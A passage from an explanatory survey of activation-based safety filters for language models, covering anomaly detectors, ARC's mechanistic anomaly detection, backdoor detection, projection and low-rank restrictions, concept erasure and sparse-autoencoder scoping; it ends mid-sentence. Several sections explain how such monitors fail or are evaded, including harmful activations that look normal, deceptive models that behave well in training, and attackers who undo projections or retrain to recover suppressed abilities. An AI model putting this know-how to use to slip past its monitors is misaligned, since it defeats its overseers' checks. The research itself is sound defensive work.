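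The distance score triggered the judge about 6 times per 100 ordinary instructions and 47 times per 100 of these XSTest questions. Both rates are far above 0.5%, the share of harmless scores that should exceed the threshold, partly because each token of an answer produces a new score. Requiring three high scores in a row kept false alarms on XSTest to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 8.9 when only one was required. Requiring five reduced them to 0.8, but attacks succeeded twice as often.

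The distance calculations added only 0.8 milliseconds to an average answer, and the full system with the judge added 190. Calling the judge every 40 tokens without a distance score gave the same false alarm rate but added 750 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues also report an average delay of 5.2 milliseconds per token for TrajGuard, compared with 42.8 for Qwen3Guard.

### A classifier with two reference points

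TrajGuard is only partly an anomaly detector. It needs 10,000 harmful instructions, and its score measures whether an activation is closer to the harmful examples than to the harmless ones, so an activation far from both can pass. For example, an activation at a distance of 20 from the harmless average and 25 from the harmful average scores −5 and passes. A true anomaly detector would flag it if most normal activations were about 8 from the harmless average.

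TrajGuard may therefore miss a kind of harm that resembles neither group, which is the case anomaly detection is supposed to cover. The second judge can't catch what the distance score misses, because it checks only the answers that the score sends to it.

### Detectors fitted to normal data alone

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) found in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that detectors perform much worse when trained without harmful examples. They fitted several detectors to about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested them on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary probe on data labelled for harm.

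Normal text varies so much that a single average may describe it poorly. Some of the detectors therefore sort the safe examples into clusters and compare each new activation with the nearest cluster. Two of them first apply a sparse autoencoder and keep only a small subset of its features. The table gives averages over the five larger models (8 to 26 billion parameters).

| Detector | Basis of the score | AUROC | Harm caught at a 5% false positive rate |
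|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | One average for all safe data | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | Several averages, each with its own spread | 0.903 | 61% |
| Frequent features | Distance to the nearest cluster, using the most common features | 0.904 | 47% |
| Learned features | Error in rebuilding the activation from features chosen for its cluster | 0.909 | 62% |
| Probe trained on labelled harm | Direction that separates harmful from harmless | 0.986 | 94% |

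The more elaborate detectors have only slightly higher AUROCs than the plain Mahalanobis distance, though two of them catch noticeably more harm at a 5% false positive rate. None performs nearly as well as the probe. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, the best detector at that 5% rate would raise about 62 correct alarms and 50,000 false ones. On the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), no detector fitted to safe data reached an AUROC of 0.80.

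These detectors use the activation at the last token of a finished answer, so the results don't show how early they could stop the model. T3, a filter by Ganguly and colleagues, by contrast works during generation, comparing embeddings of the text with those of about 40,000 safe prompts. Running it inside vLLM every 20 tokens slowed generation by 1.5% on a batch of 500 prompts and 6% on a batch of 5,000.

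### A signature for one domain

Normal activations are easier to define when a model is deployed for a narrower purpose. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, fit a detector to text from one domain, such as business news, and use it to flag text from outside that domain. They track how the active features change from one layer to the next, on the theory that these changes are similar for texts from the same domain.

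They worked with two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and ready-made sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer. For each text, they average each feature's strength over all tokens, drop features that are common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest in each layer. From the domain's texts they then estimate the probability that feature $j$ in layer $\ell$ follows feature $i$ in the layer before:

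$$p_{i \to j} = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + \alpha D}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of texts in which both features were among the ten strongest in their layers, $n_i$ is the sum of those counts over all $j$, and $D$ is the number of features. The constant $\alpha$ keeps the probability of an unseen pair above zero. To get the anomaly score, $-\ln p$ is averaged over the 100 feature pairs for each pair of adjacent layers, and then over all pairs of adjacent layers.

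Suppose feature $i$ was among the strongest in 100 texts. Ten features follow it each time, so $n_i$ is 1,000. If $j$ followed it in 80 of those texts and $\alpha$ is 1, the probability is 81/17,000 and the pair adds 5.3 to the average. A pair that never occurred in the domain adds 9.7.

The changes between layers contain extra information. A simpler version that checked only for familiar features in single layers had an AUROC of 0.845. Checking for familiar pairs in adjacent layers raised it to 0.916, and checking for triples gave no further gain.

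Shaheen and Mendelson compared their method with a strong alternative that needs extra training and a second model. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the domain and compares the probabilities that the two models give to a text. When the outside texts were very different from the domain, the alternative was almost perfect, with AUROCs above 0.99, while the feature method reached 0.92 to 0.99. When the domain was one of four news categories and the outside texts came from the other three, the feature method did better, averaging 0.92 against 0.77 on the smaller model and 0.85 against 0.75 on the larger.

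The detector failed on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant whose domain is 150 specific tasks. To catch 95% of the out-of-scope requests, it had to reject 83% of the legitimate ones with the smaller model and 48% with the larger one. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to tell such tasks apart. A company that wants its assistant to handle card payments but not loans may have the same problem.

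Some of the errors in the news test depended on how the domain was defined. When the domain was business, the technology articles that looked most normal covered topics such as Intel's profits, which a business editor would also accept as business news.

### The usual result for an unusual reason

The detectors above look for unusual activations, regardless of how the model uses them. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed looking instead for unusual reasons behind a model's behaviour. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* connects this to "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model represents but doesn't report.

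ARC's example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. In the training data, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. Later, the model might predict the same picture because a thief will replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the cameras. The computation behind that prediction should differ from the computation in training, even though the prediction looks normal.

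In the simplest version of the proposal, a behaviour has several separate reasons, and reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the training cases. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but the developer can choose the data carefully enough to be confident that bad reasons account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$. Any set of reasons $S$ might then be the complete set of good ones if

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k p_k$$

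For a new case, the detector finds which of the sets that satisfy this condition explains the least of the behaviour. If that set explains little or nothing, the detector flags the case.

Suppose the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it (97.9% of cases), because the guards stop a thief (2%), or because someone tampers with the cameras (0.1%), and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5%. If we leave out tampering, the other explanations still cover 99.9% of cases, so the detector flags tampering. If we leave out the guards instead, the rest cover only 98%, less than the required 99.5%, so the detector treats a stopped theft as normal. But if guards had stopped thieves in only 0.2% of the training cases, the detector would flag a stopped theft too.

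ARC considers this problem severe. A new and clever way of protecting the diamond could raise as much suspicion as tampering. One possible remedy is to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate. When guards stop a thief, both sensors give normal readings for the same reason, because the diamond is still there, but a successful thief has to fool each sensor separately. ARC had not worked out how to build this into the method.

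The proposal also did not precisely define "explanation", and ARC thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible.

ARC hopes the idea will also help with deceptive models, which behave well in training only because they expect this to serve other goals later. When such a model acts against its users, a detector might flag a different mechanism behind its behavior. But the detector might also flag nothing, because the model could have been doing whatever best serves its goals all along.

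### Tests on "quirky" models

Researchers can't yet test ARC's full proposal, but they can test simpler detectors on models that have two known ways of reaching an answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for this purpose in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained the models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 other names.

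They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four names from the first group. The detectors then had to pick out the faulty mode on hard questions with names not used in the fitting. Most tasks were easier in an earlier version of the test that used only two names, Alice and Bob, probably because a detector could simply recognise the name.

Johnston and colleagues tried the Mahalanobis distance, several other distance measures and a more mechanistic method, attribution patching. Attribution patching estimates how much each part of the model contributes to the answer, which brings it closer to ARC's interest in reasons. Averaged over all tasks, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The best attribution detector had 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama.

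The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC over the detectors for four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On city populations, the detectors did well on one model and no better than chance on the other, although both had learned the faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. Detectors also tended to succeed and fail together. Results from the Mahalanobis distance and a simple count of unfamiliar features had a correlation of 0.99, so combining the two would add little.

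The detectors did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. That fits ARC's aim, since the model still reached the answer for an unusual reason. However, a filter that stopped the model at those alarms would interrupt correct answers.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that the mechanistic methods did not consistently beat methods that use only activations. Methods that score a batch of cases together did better than those that score one at a time. Batch scoring could help in an overnight review, but a filter that stops answers midway has to score each case as it arrives.

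### Unusual but harmless

The conformal calibration that Einbinder and colleagues used can also limit false alarms here, but only while harmless conversations resemble the calibration data, and users keep raising new subjects.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect by adding everyday sentence completions and helpful-assistant conversations, two kinds of harmless text that were new to the detectors. The false positive rate ranged from 12% to 92%, depending on the model. On three of the six models, the AUROC of the frequent-features detector fell below 0.5, so a random harmful text was more likely than not to look more normal than a random harmless one.

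They largely fixed this by adjusting the score separately in each cluster, which worked because new harmless text and harmful text tended to fall into different clusters. The false positive rate dropped to at most 4.1%, and the AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. The adjustment used 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, so the detector does depend on examples of harm, though on far fewer than a probe usually does. The test doesn't show how the detector would handle a third unfamiliar subject.

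The same weakness can make a detector look better than it is. T3 flagged only 2% of harmless texts when set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in OffensEval, a collection of tweets. But the harmless texts were instructions to a chatbot, so a filter that only recognised tweets would have done as well. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, T3 flagged 22% to 25%.

These errors matter less when the operator wants to limit the model to one purpose. In a general assistant, they affect people with uncommon interests or ways of writing. Shaheen and Mendelson warn that their method could reject some groups of users more often than others. Sending flagged cases to a second judge, as TrajGuard does, would spare many of these users.

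### Harmful but normal inside

The opposite error arises when a harmful request produces ordinary activations. In the example with variances of 9 and 1, suppose a filter flags squared distances above 4. A harmful activation at (5, 0) scores 2.8 and passes, while a harmless one at (0, 2.5) scores 6.25 and is flagged.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, derives this limit for any filter that compares activations at a single layer with a benign reference, such as a region or a subspace. Let $a(h, R)$ measure how well the activation $h$ matches the reference $R$. The filter intervenes only when

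$$a(h, R) < \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. If an attacker can make a harmful conversation produce activations that match the reference at least this well, the filter never intervenes. Checking again at every token doesn't help while the activations continue to match.

The result follows almost directly from the definition of such a filter and doesn't establish that attackers can produce these activations in practice. Mitra ran experiments on that question, but according to a notice added in November 2026, errors in the evaluation code leave the results unsupported.

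The limit applies to the single-layer detectors that Chen and colleagues fitted to safe data. A probe trained on labelled harm can sometimes do better. If harmful and harmless activations differ within the normal region, the probe can learn a boundary between them, which a detector fitted only to normal data has no basis for placing. More safe data wouldn't help. Chen and colleagues prove that their frequent-features detector can learn the normal region from a manageable number of safe examples, but they note that whether this region excludes harm also depends on what the harmful inputs look like.

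Mitra's derivation does not cover TrajGuard or Shaheen and Mendelson's method, because both use several layers. An attacker would have to make the activations look normal in every one of those layers, which is presumably harder, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

T3 uses text instead of activations and has a similar weakness. When set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, its better version flagged 16% of harmless ones on AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful requests. It flagged 59% on HarmBench and 81% on XSTest, whose harmful questions are short and plainly worded. Ganguly and colleagues' expectation that harmful prompts must look unusual holds for only some collections.

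*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) doesn't use activations, but it still compares new inputs with trusted data. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples affect a model's output, and flags an input if the trusted examples can't account for what the model does on it.

The method detected backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in language models. It worked even when the attack disguised the activations well enough to evade detectors that rely on them. The evidence for other kinds of anomaly is preliminary. The method also needs gradients, which a model doesn't compute when it generates text, so running it at every token would probably take much more compute than measuring a distance.

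## Keeping only the dimensions that a task needs

A filter could remove the part of a model's activations that strays from normal and let the model continue, instead of stopping it. If a task uses only a few of the thousands of directions in activation space, an operator could keep those and discard the rest at every token. Abilities that depend on the discarded directions, such as a bank assistant's knowledge of virology, might then disappear. The filter's errors would worsen answers on the intended task rather than cause false alarms.

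Dimensionality reduction means reducing data to fewer directions. Most of the evidence on using it as a safeguard comes from research with other aims, such as compressing models, speeding them up or finding where they carry out a task.

### Projecting an activation

The filter needs the average activation $\mu$ and a set of $k$ directions to keep. The directions have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and form the columns of a matrix $U$. The filter replaces each activation $h$ with

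$$h' = \mu + UU^{\top}(h-\mu)$$

The product $U^{\top}(h-\mu)$ gives how far the activation $h$ is from the average $\mu$ along each of the $k$ kept directions. Multiplying by $U$ turns those $k$ numbers back into a vector of the original size, so the later layers can run as usual.

Suppose $h$ is (4, 1, 3), the average is (1, 1, 1) and the filter keeps the first two axes. The departure from the average is (3, 0, 2). The filter sets the 2 to 0, which leaves (3, 0, 0). Adding the average back gives (4, 1, 1).

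The projection removes a feature that lies along the third axis but only weakens one along (1, 0, 1). The strength of the second feature, measured as the dot product of (1, 0, 1) with the departure from the average, falls from 3 + 2 = 5 to 3, so it keeps 60%. A projection removes a feature completely only if the feature's direction is perpendicular to everything the filter keeps.

### The directions that vary most

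Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to choose directions. The first principal component is the direction along which the recorded activations vary most. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining variance, among those perpendicular to the earlier ones. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along component $j$ and there are $d$ components, the first $k$ explain this share of the total:

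$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}$$

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses by counting the components needed to bring this share close to 1.

A task can depend on a direction with little variance, so dimensions are not dispensable just because a few others capture most of the variance. Suppose a bank assistant's activations have a variance of 9 along an axis that tracks the length of the message, and 1 along an axis that tracks whether the customer has lost a card. Keeping only the first component preserves 90% of the variance but discards the information about the lost card, which the assistant needs.

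*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 by keeping only the leading components in blocks 3 to 8. The unedited model had a perplexity of 47, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.

| Dimensions kept, out of 768 | Variance explained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
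| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Even the last 0.1% of the variance contained information the model needed. In a middle layer of Mistral 7B, the 128 leading components overlapped by only 4% with the 128 directions that best predicted the final layer's output. Two random sets of 128 directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3% on the usual measure.

Salfati explains this by defining a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes along it, and reports that sensitivity is about the same in every direction. But if sensitivity is about the same, importance would increase with variance, which is the opposite of the experiment's result.

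More likely, a few huge values dominate the variance without carrying much information. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the first component explains 5% of the variance at the input and more than 90% in layers 3 to 7, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, found that a single entry of Qwen3-8B's activations accounts for 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onward. The first token of the text contributes more than half of that entry's squared size.

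Useful directions can account for very little of the variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) studies directions that separate true statements from false ones. In five of nine tasks, the truth direction accounted for about 1% of the variance or less, while the largest direction perpendicular to it accounted for 28% to 43%. A filter that kept only the highest-variance components could therefore discard the truth direction.

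### Learning the directions from the model's output

Kean and Boix-Adsera instead choose the directions by their effect on the model's answers. They call the result a minimal viable subspace, the smallest subspace that preserves performance on a task when everything outside it is removed. They wanted to find out whether language models have specialised machinery for logic, as the human brain seems to, and did not develop the method as a safeguard.

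They freeze the model's weights and adjust $U$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(U) = E_x\Big[\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_U(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the unedited model's probability for the next token $y$ after prompt $x$, and $p_U$ is the probability when one layer's activations pass through the projection. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If the unedited model gives one token a probability of 1 and the edited model gives it 1/2, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The method doesn't need to be given correct answers because it copies the unedited model's predictions, including its mistakes.

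The search runs separately for each number of directions (the rank) and for each of 15 depths in each model. The smallest rank that works is only an upper bound on the rank needed, because the search can miss a smaller solution. In some of Qwen3-8B's early layers, the divergence stalled near 0.69 until the researchers forced the subspace to include the entries with huge values. Including two of them reduced the divergence at layer 6 from about 0.67 to 0.003.

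The researchers fitted subspaces for only one task. The model reads two premises and a conclusion, then answers 1 if the argument is valid or 2 if it is invalid. For example, the correct answer is 2 for "If the desk is cool, then it is pink. The desk is pink. Therefore, the desk is cool." The task generally needed fewer directions at later layers. Two of 4,096 directions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one of 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B.

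Kean and Boix-Adsera then tested other abilities, both when keeping only this subspace and when removing only this subspace. The table combines the results for the two models.

| Ability | Only the subspace kept | Only the subspace removed |
|---|---|---|
| Judging new syllogisms (97% to 99% before editing) | 96% to 99% | 50% to 51%, about chance |
| Factual knowledge, word recall, cognitive control, arithmetic | At or below chance | Unchanged |
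| Predicting ordinary text | Much worse | Almost unchanged |

The first column, which is the relevant one for a safeguard, shows that the model lost almost every other ability. But it also lost the ability to write ordinary text. That doesn't matter for a task with a one-character answer, but a bank's assistant has to write sentences, so it would need a much larger subspace. The experiment doesn't show whether a subspace large enough for fluent English would still exclude virology.

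The low ranks may also be due less to the nature of logic than to where in the model the researchers looked. The layers before the projection run unedited, and by layer 21 of Qwen3-8B an ordinary probe could already classify arguments as valid or invalid almost perfectly. A subspace of one or two directions may mostly encode a result that earlier layers have already computed. Multi-step deduction, which requires more than one such result, got worse both when the researchers kept only the subspace and when they removed it.

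Projecting at a late layer can also fail to suppress other abilities. When only a two-dimensional logic subspace was kept, Qwen3-8B could again tell sentences from nonsense if the projection was applied at layer 26, and recall words from a list if it was applied at layer 30. Both tasks used the answers 1 and 2, as the logic task did. At the last layer tested, removing the subspace reduced the model's score on general-knowledge questions to 0% when the answers were 1 and 2, but had no effect when they were A and B. The subspace at that layer was carrying the answer format, which harmless and harmful questions can share.

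### Restricting rank as a safeguard

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, do propose low rank as a safeguard. They borrow the security principle of least privilege, under which each user gets only the access that a task requires. Their method restricts the model's weights instead of its activations. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with the product of two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses only the first $g$ columns of $B$ and rows of $A$:

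$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_{:,i}\,A_{i,:}$$

The output of that matrix can then vary in at most $g$ directions, and an operator can raise or lower $g$ for each request. Cutting the rank of a trained model ruined its predictions, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to work at many ranks.

Lowering the rank mainly removed the ability to solve hard problems. On simple tests such as checking whether brackets match, models could still solve easy cases after large cuts in rank but failed harder ones. Llama-3.2-1B still scored at least 96% on all three tests at a rank of 128 out of 2,048. A general cut in rank would therefore be a poor safeguard against harmful requests that are easy to answer.

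Rauba and colleagues searched for combinations of layers and ranks that lowered scores on chosen subjects while preserving the others. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, they suppressed chemistry alone, or chemistry and biology together, with little effect on other subjects. This search needs test questions on the unwanted subject, so someone must still list the harms, which keeping only what a task needs was supposed to make unnecessary. Rauba and colleagues also warn that adaptive prompts or further training might recover the suppressed abilities.

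In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) instead remove from the model's weights a few directions linked to hazardous knowledge. They find that strong enough retraining partly restores the lost ability.

### Frozen and retrained probes

Researchers often use a probe to check whether an edit has removed a feature. They can train the probe on the original activations and apply it unchanged to the edited ones (a frozen probe), or train a new probe on the edited activations (a retrained probe). These two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the feature was removed.

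In the three-number example, suppose that texts with a certain feature differ from the average by (3, 0, 2) and texts without it by (0, 0, 0). A probe along (1, 0, 1) with a threshold of 4 separates them, since their scores are 5 and 0. The projection lowers the score of texts with the feature to 3, so the frozen probe misses them. A retrained probe would have a threshold between 0 and 3 and make no mistakes.

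Removing the probe's own direction doesn't solve the problem, because a new probe can still detect the feature. Subtracting the part of (3, 0, 2) that lies along (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, 0, −0.5). The old probe scores this 0, but a new probe along (1, 0, −1) scores it 1, compared with 0 for texts without the feature.

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same thing in real models. They studied methods that remove "language" directions from activations to help a model reason in many languages. They took mathematics problems in 11 languages, found ten directions that distinguish the languages' average activations, and removed them:

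$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

They then tested whether a probe could still identify the language of a problem. As a control, they removed the ten leading principal components, which are computed without language labels. The table gives the probes' accuracy at one middle layer of each model. Random guessing would score about 9%.

| Model | Frozen probe, language directions removed | Frozen probe, principal components removed | Retrained probe, either removed |
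|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% |

The edit did not erase the language, even though the frozen probe lost most of its accuracy in three of the models. The retrained probe scored at least 99.7% across all layers and settings, including the removal of up to 100 directions.

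A drop in the frozen probe's accuracy doesn't show that the removed directions were specific to language, because removing the principal components lowered it about as much. Removing ten random directions did not lower it.

The language directions captured only part of the difference between a problem's activations in two languages. On one set of problems, they accounted for only 24% to 45% of it at the layers where they captured least. Weakening directions without deleting them removes even less, because a new probe can undo the shrinkage with larger weights. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), newly trained probes scored 89.3% both before and after such an edit.

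### What the model can still use

A retrained probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Punglia and colleagues edited each layer separately and didn't pass the edited activations on to later layers, so the probe results don't show how the edits would affect the model's answers. Like a frozen probe, those later layers have weights that were set before the edit, so they may be unable to detect a feature that a newly trained probe would find easily.

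In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, editing the language directions did change the answers. The researchers weakened these directions in the middle layers and strengthened them near the output. The setting that raised mathematical accuracy most, from 62.8% to 65.8%, also lowered the share of answers in the requested language from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the requested language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%, a drop that an operator measuring only accuracy would have missed.

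The right test depends on what an attacker can do. An attacker who can only send prompts cannot change the later layers, so the operator should test the edited model's answers against people who adapt their prompts. An attacker who has the weights can remove the projection or train the later layers to use whatever is left. A frozen probe provides no reassurance against this attacker, but a retrained probe better indicates what the attacker could still exploit.

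Even a retrained probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tests methods for making an image classifier forget one category. With four of the methods, the classifier's own accuracy on that category fell to about 0%, but a new probe still recognised 70% to 83% of the images. The same kind of probe scored 45% on a model trained from scratch without the category, because general visual features are enough to recognise many of the images. A safeguard that lowered the probe's accuracy to 45% would therefore have removed everything specific to the category.

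Rauba and colleagues used a retrained probe to check whether low rank removes an ability or only hides it. They told Pythia-1B to write a poem about the moon instead of saying whether brackets matched. At ranks of 512 and above, the model's accuracy on the bracket task fell to near chance, but a probe could still recover the correct answer from its activations. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe's accuracy also fell to near chance. The information seemed to be gone, but the model could no longer do the task when asked normally. The researchers didn't run this test on the suppressed chemistry knowledge.

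### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) partly solves the problem of retrained probes recovering a removed feature. It makes the smallest edit that removes the correlation between the feature and every entry of the activation. On the data used to fit the edit, no linear probe can then do better than always giving the same answer, even after retraining.

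The guarantee holds only where the edit is made. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applies LEACE to a model's representation of how extended an object is in space. Before the edit, a linear probe explained 90% of the variation in this quantity, and afterwards a retrained probe explained none. But after the next attention step, which combines information from different tokens, a probe could read the quantity almost as well as in the unedited model. The model had evidently recomputed it from the remaining information, so a safeguard of this kind would probably have to act at many layers.

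The guarantee also covers only linear probes. Suppose a feature is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it's absent. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note that nonlinear probes can readily recover attributes that linear methods have removed.

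Their alternative is an autoencoder that compresses each activation into a code with as little information about the attribute as possible. A second network rebuilds the activation from the code and the attribute together, so the code must keep everything else. On biographies encoded by the language model BERT, separate probes of the code identified gender about 56% of the time, close to chance, and profession about 74% of the time. The best earlier method reached about 61% for profession with similar gender erasure.

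Simai and colleagues prove that erasure is complete if the code is independent of the attribute and the rebuilding is perfect, but training isn't guaranteed to achieve either. The proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. That assumption is a serious obstacle for safety filters, because dangerous virology depends on ordinary biology. A model that keeps all of its biology will also keep much of the knowledge that dangerous virology requires.

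Keeping only a few directions suppresses more information than removing a few. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection to erase a concept, and reports that the concept became steadily harder to recover as the number of preserved dimensions fell. Kean and Boix-Adsera's two-dimensional subspace is an extreme case, since later layers receive only two numbers per token that can vary. Most useful tasks need more dimensions, but each added direction may also let unwanted information through. Sparse autoencoders give an operator finer control, with many individual features to choose from when limiting a model to one purpose.

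### The cost of a projection

Projecting an activation with $d$ entries onto $k$ directions takes about $4dk$ operations, half to measure the activation along the directions and half to rebuild it. For two directions in Qwen3-8B, that is about 33,000 operations per token. The model itself takes roughly 16 billion, so the projection adds about one part in 490,000. Keeping 256 directions at every one of the 36 layers would add about 1%. These counts apply when the software multiplies by $U^{\top}$ first and then by $U$. Multiplying the two matrices together in advance and applying the result would make the two-direction projection take about 1,000 times as many operations.

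Low rank can also make a model faster. Thomas (2026), in *Gated Subspace Inference for Transformer Acceleration*, splits the input $x$ of each weight matrix $W$ into a part inside a subspace and a remainder $r$:

$$Wx = (WU)(U^{\top}x) + Wr$$

The software computes the small matrix $WU$ once and stores it. For each token, it computes the ratio of the length of $r$ to the length of $x$. If the ratio is below a limit, such as 0.1, it skips the last term, which avoids reading the full weight matrix from memory. Otherwise it does the full computation. For example, if the subspace is the first two axes, the activation (4, 1, 3) has a remainder of length 3 and a total length of 5.1. The ratio is 0.59, so the software would do the full computation.

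For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Thomas calculates that using a subspace of 256 out of 4,096 directions reduces the amount of weight data read by a factor of 15.6 with no loss of quality. This isn't a measured speed-up, which would require purpose-built software. The calculation assumes that 99.8% of tokens can skip the last term, but the same paper reports only 53% for one middle layer, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

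Thomas also tried discarding the remainder for every token, as a safeguard would. With 128 directions, perplexity rose by 52% and the generated text barely resembled the original. With 256, the text was identical to the original. But the experiments used a single 512-token passage, apparently both to choose the directions and to test them, so a subspace that worked there might fail on other text.

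The speed-up is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, so it removes no abilities. If someone asked a bank's assistant about virology, the activations would probably have a large remainder, and the software would use the full weights. A safeguard would have to discard the remainder instead, and it would also do so when a customer asked an unusual but legitimate question.

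## Sparse autoencoder filters that limit a model to one purpose

Many companies use a general model for one narrow job. A Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, ran a customer-service chatbot with instructions to keep to its purpose, but visitors soon got it to write Python scripts at the dealer's expense. In their post *Scoping LLMs*, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues use this case to argue that a deployed model should be harmless and also stay within its job. The instructions failed because the model behind the chatbot could still program. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could limit the model itself by passing on only the features the job requires.

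### Listing what to keep

The principle of least privilege, which Rauba and colleagues applied to a model's weights, comes from computer security, where it also protects against unforeseen threats. If a payroll clerk can open the salary files but not the customer database, a thief with the clerk's password can't reach the database either. Firewalls often follow a related rule called default deny, which blocks every connection that an administrator hasn't allowed.

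*On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, Hernandez's 2025 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies least privilege to language models under the name "passive scoping". Developers specify the knowledge and abilities the model should keep and restrict everything else by default, including abilities nobody planned. Hernandez therefore argues that it would reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system as well as the risk from jailbreaks.

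The developer doesn't have to list every harm but still has to predict what legitimate users will need. A bank that doesn't foresee questions about whether travel insurance covers an epidemic will fail the customers who ask them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, an activation with 4,096 entries could represent at most 4,096 features. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent many more by using nearly perpendicular directions, which works because few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate these features. It has many more features than the activation has entries. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) describes designs that typically have 16 times as many.

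The first part, the encoder, turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how strongly one feature is present, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the results. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

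Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths.

Researchers train both parts on recorded activations and leave the language model unchanged. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to exactly 0. Suppose two features with strengths 3 and 1 reconstruct an activation with an error of 0.5, and six features with a total strength of 7 reconstruct it with an error of 0.3. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the losses are 0.9 and 1.0, so training favours the two features despite their larger error.

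The penalty also makes the active features weaker than they should be. Some newer designs avoid this by using a different sparsity rule. One keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each token. Another, JumpReLU, sets every feature below a threshold to 0 and leaves the rest at full strength. Nobody labels the features in advance, so researchers work out what each one represents by looking at the text that activates it.

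### From autoencoder to filter

To build a filter, an operator first collects text from the intended job, such as a bank's past conversations with customers, and records the model's activations at one layer. To choose the features, the operator can either take an autoencoder trained on all kinds of text and keep the features that are often active on the bank's text, or train a new autoencoder on the bank's text alone, so that every feature in its dictionary comes from that text.

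While the model runs, the software replaces each activation at that layer with

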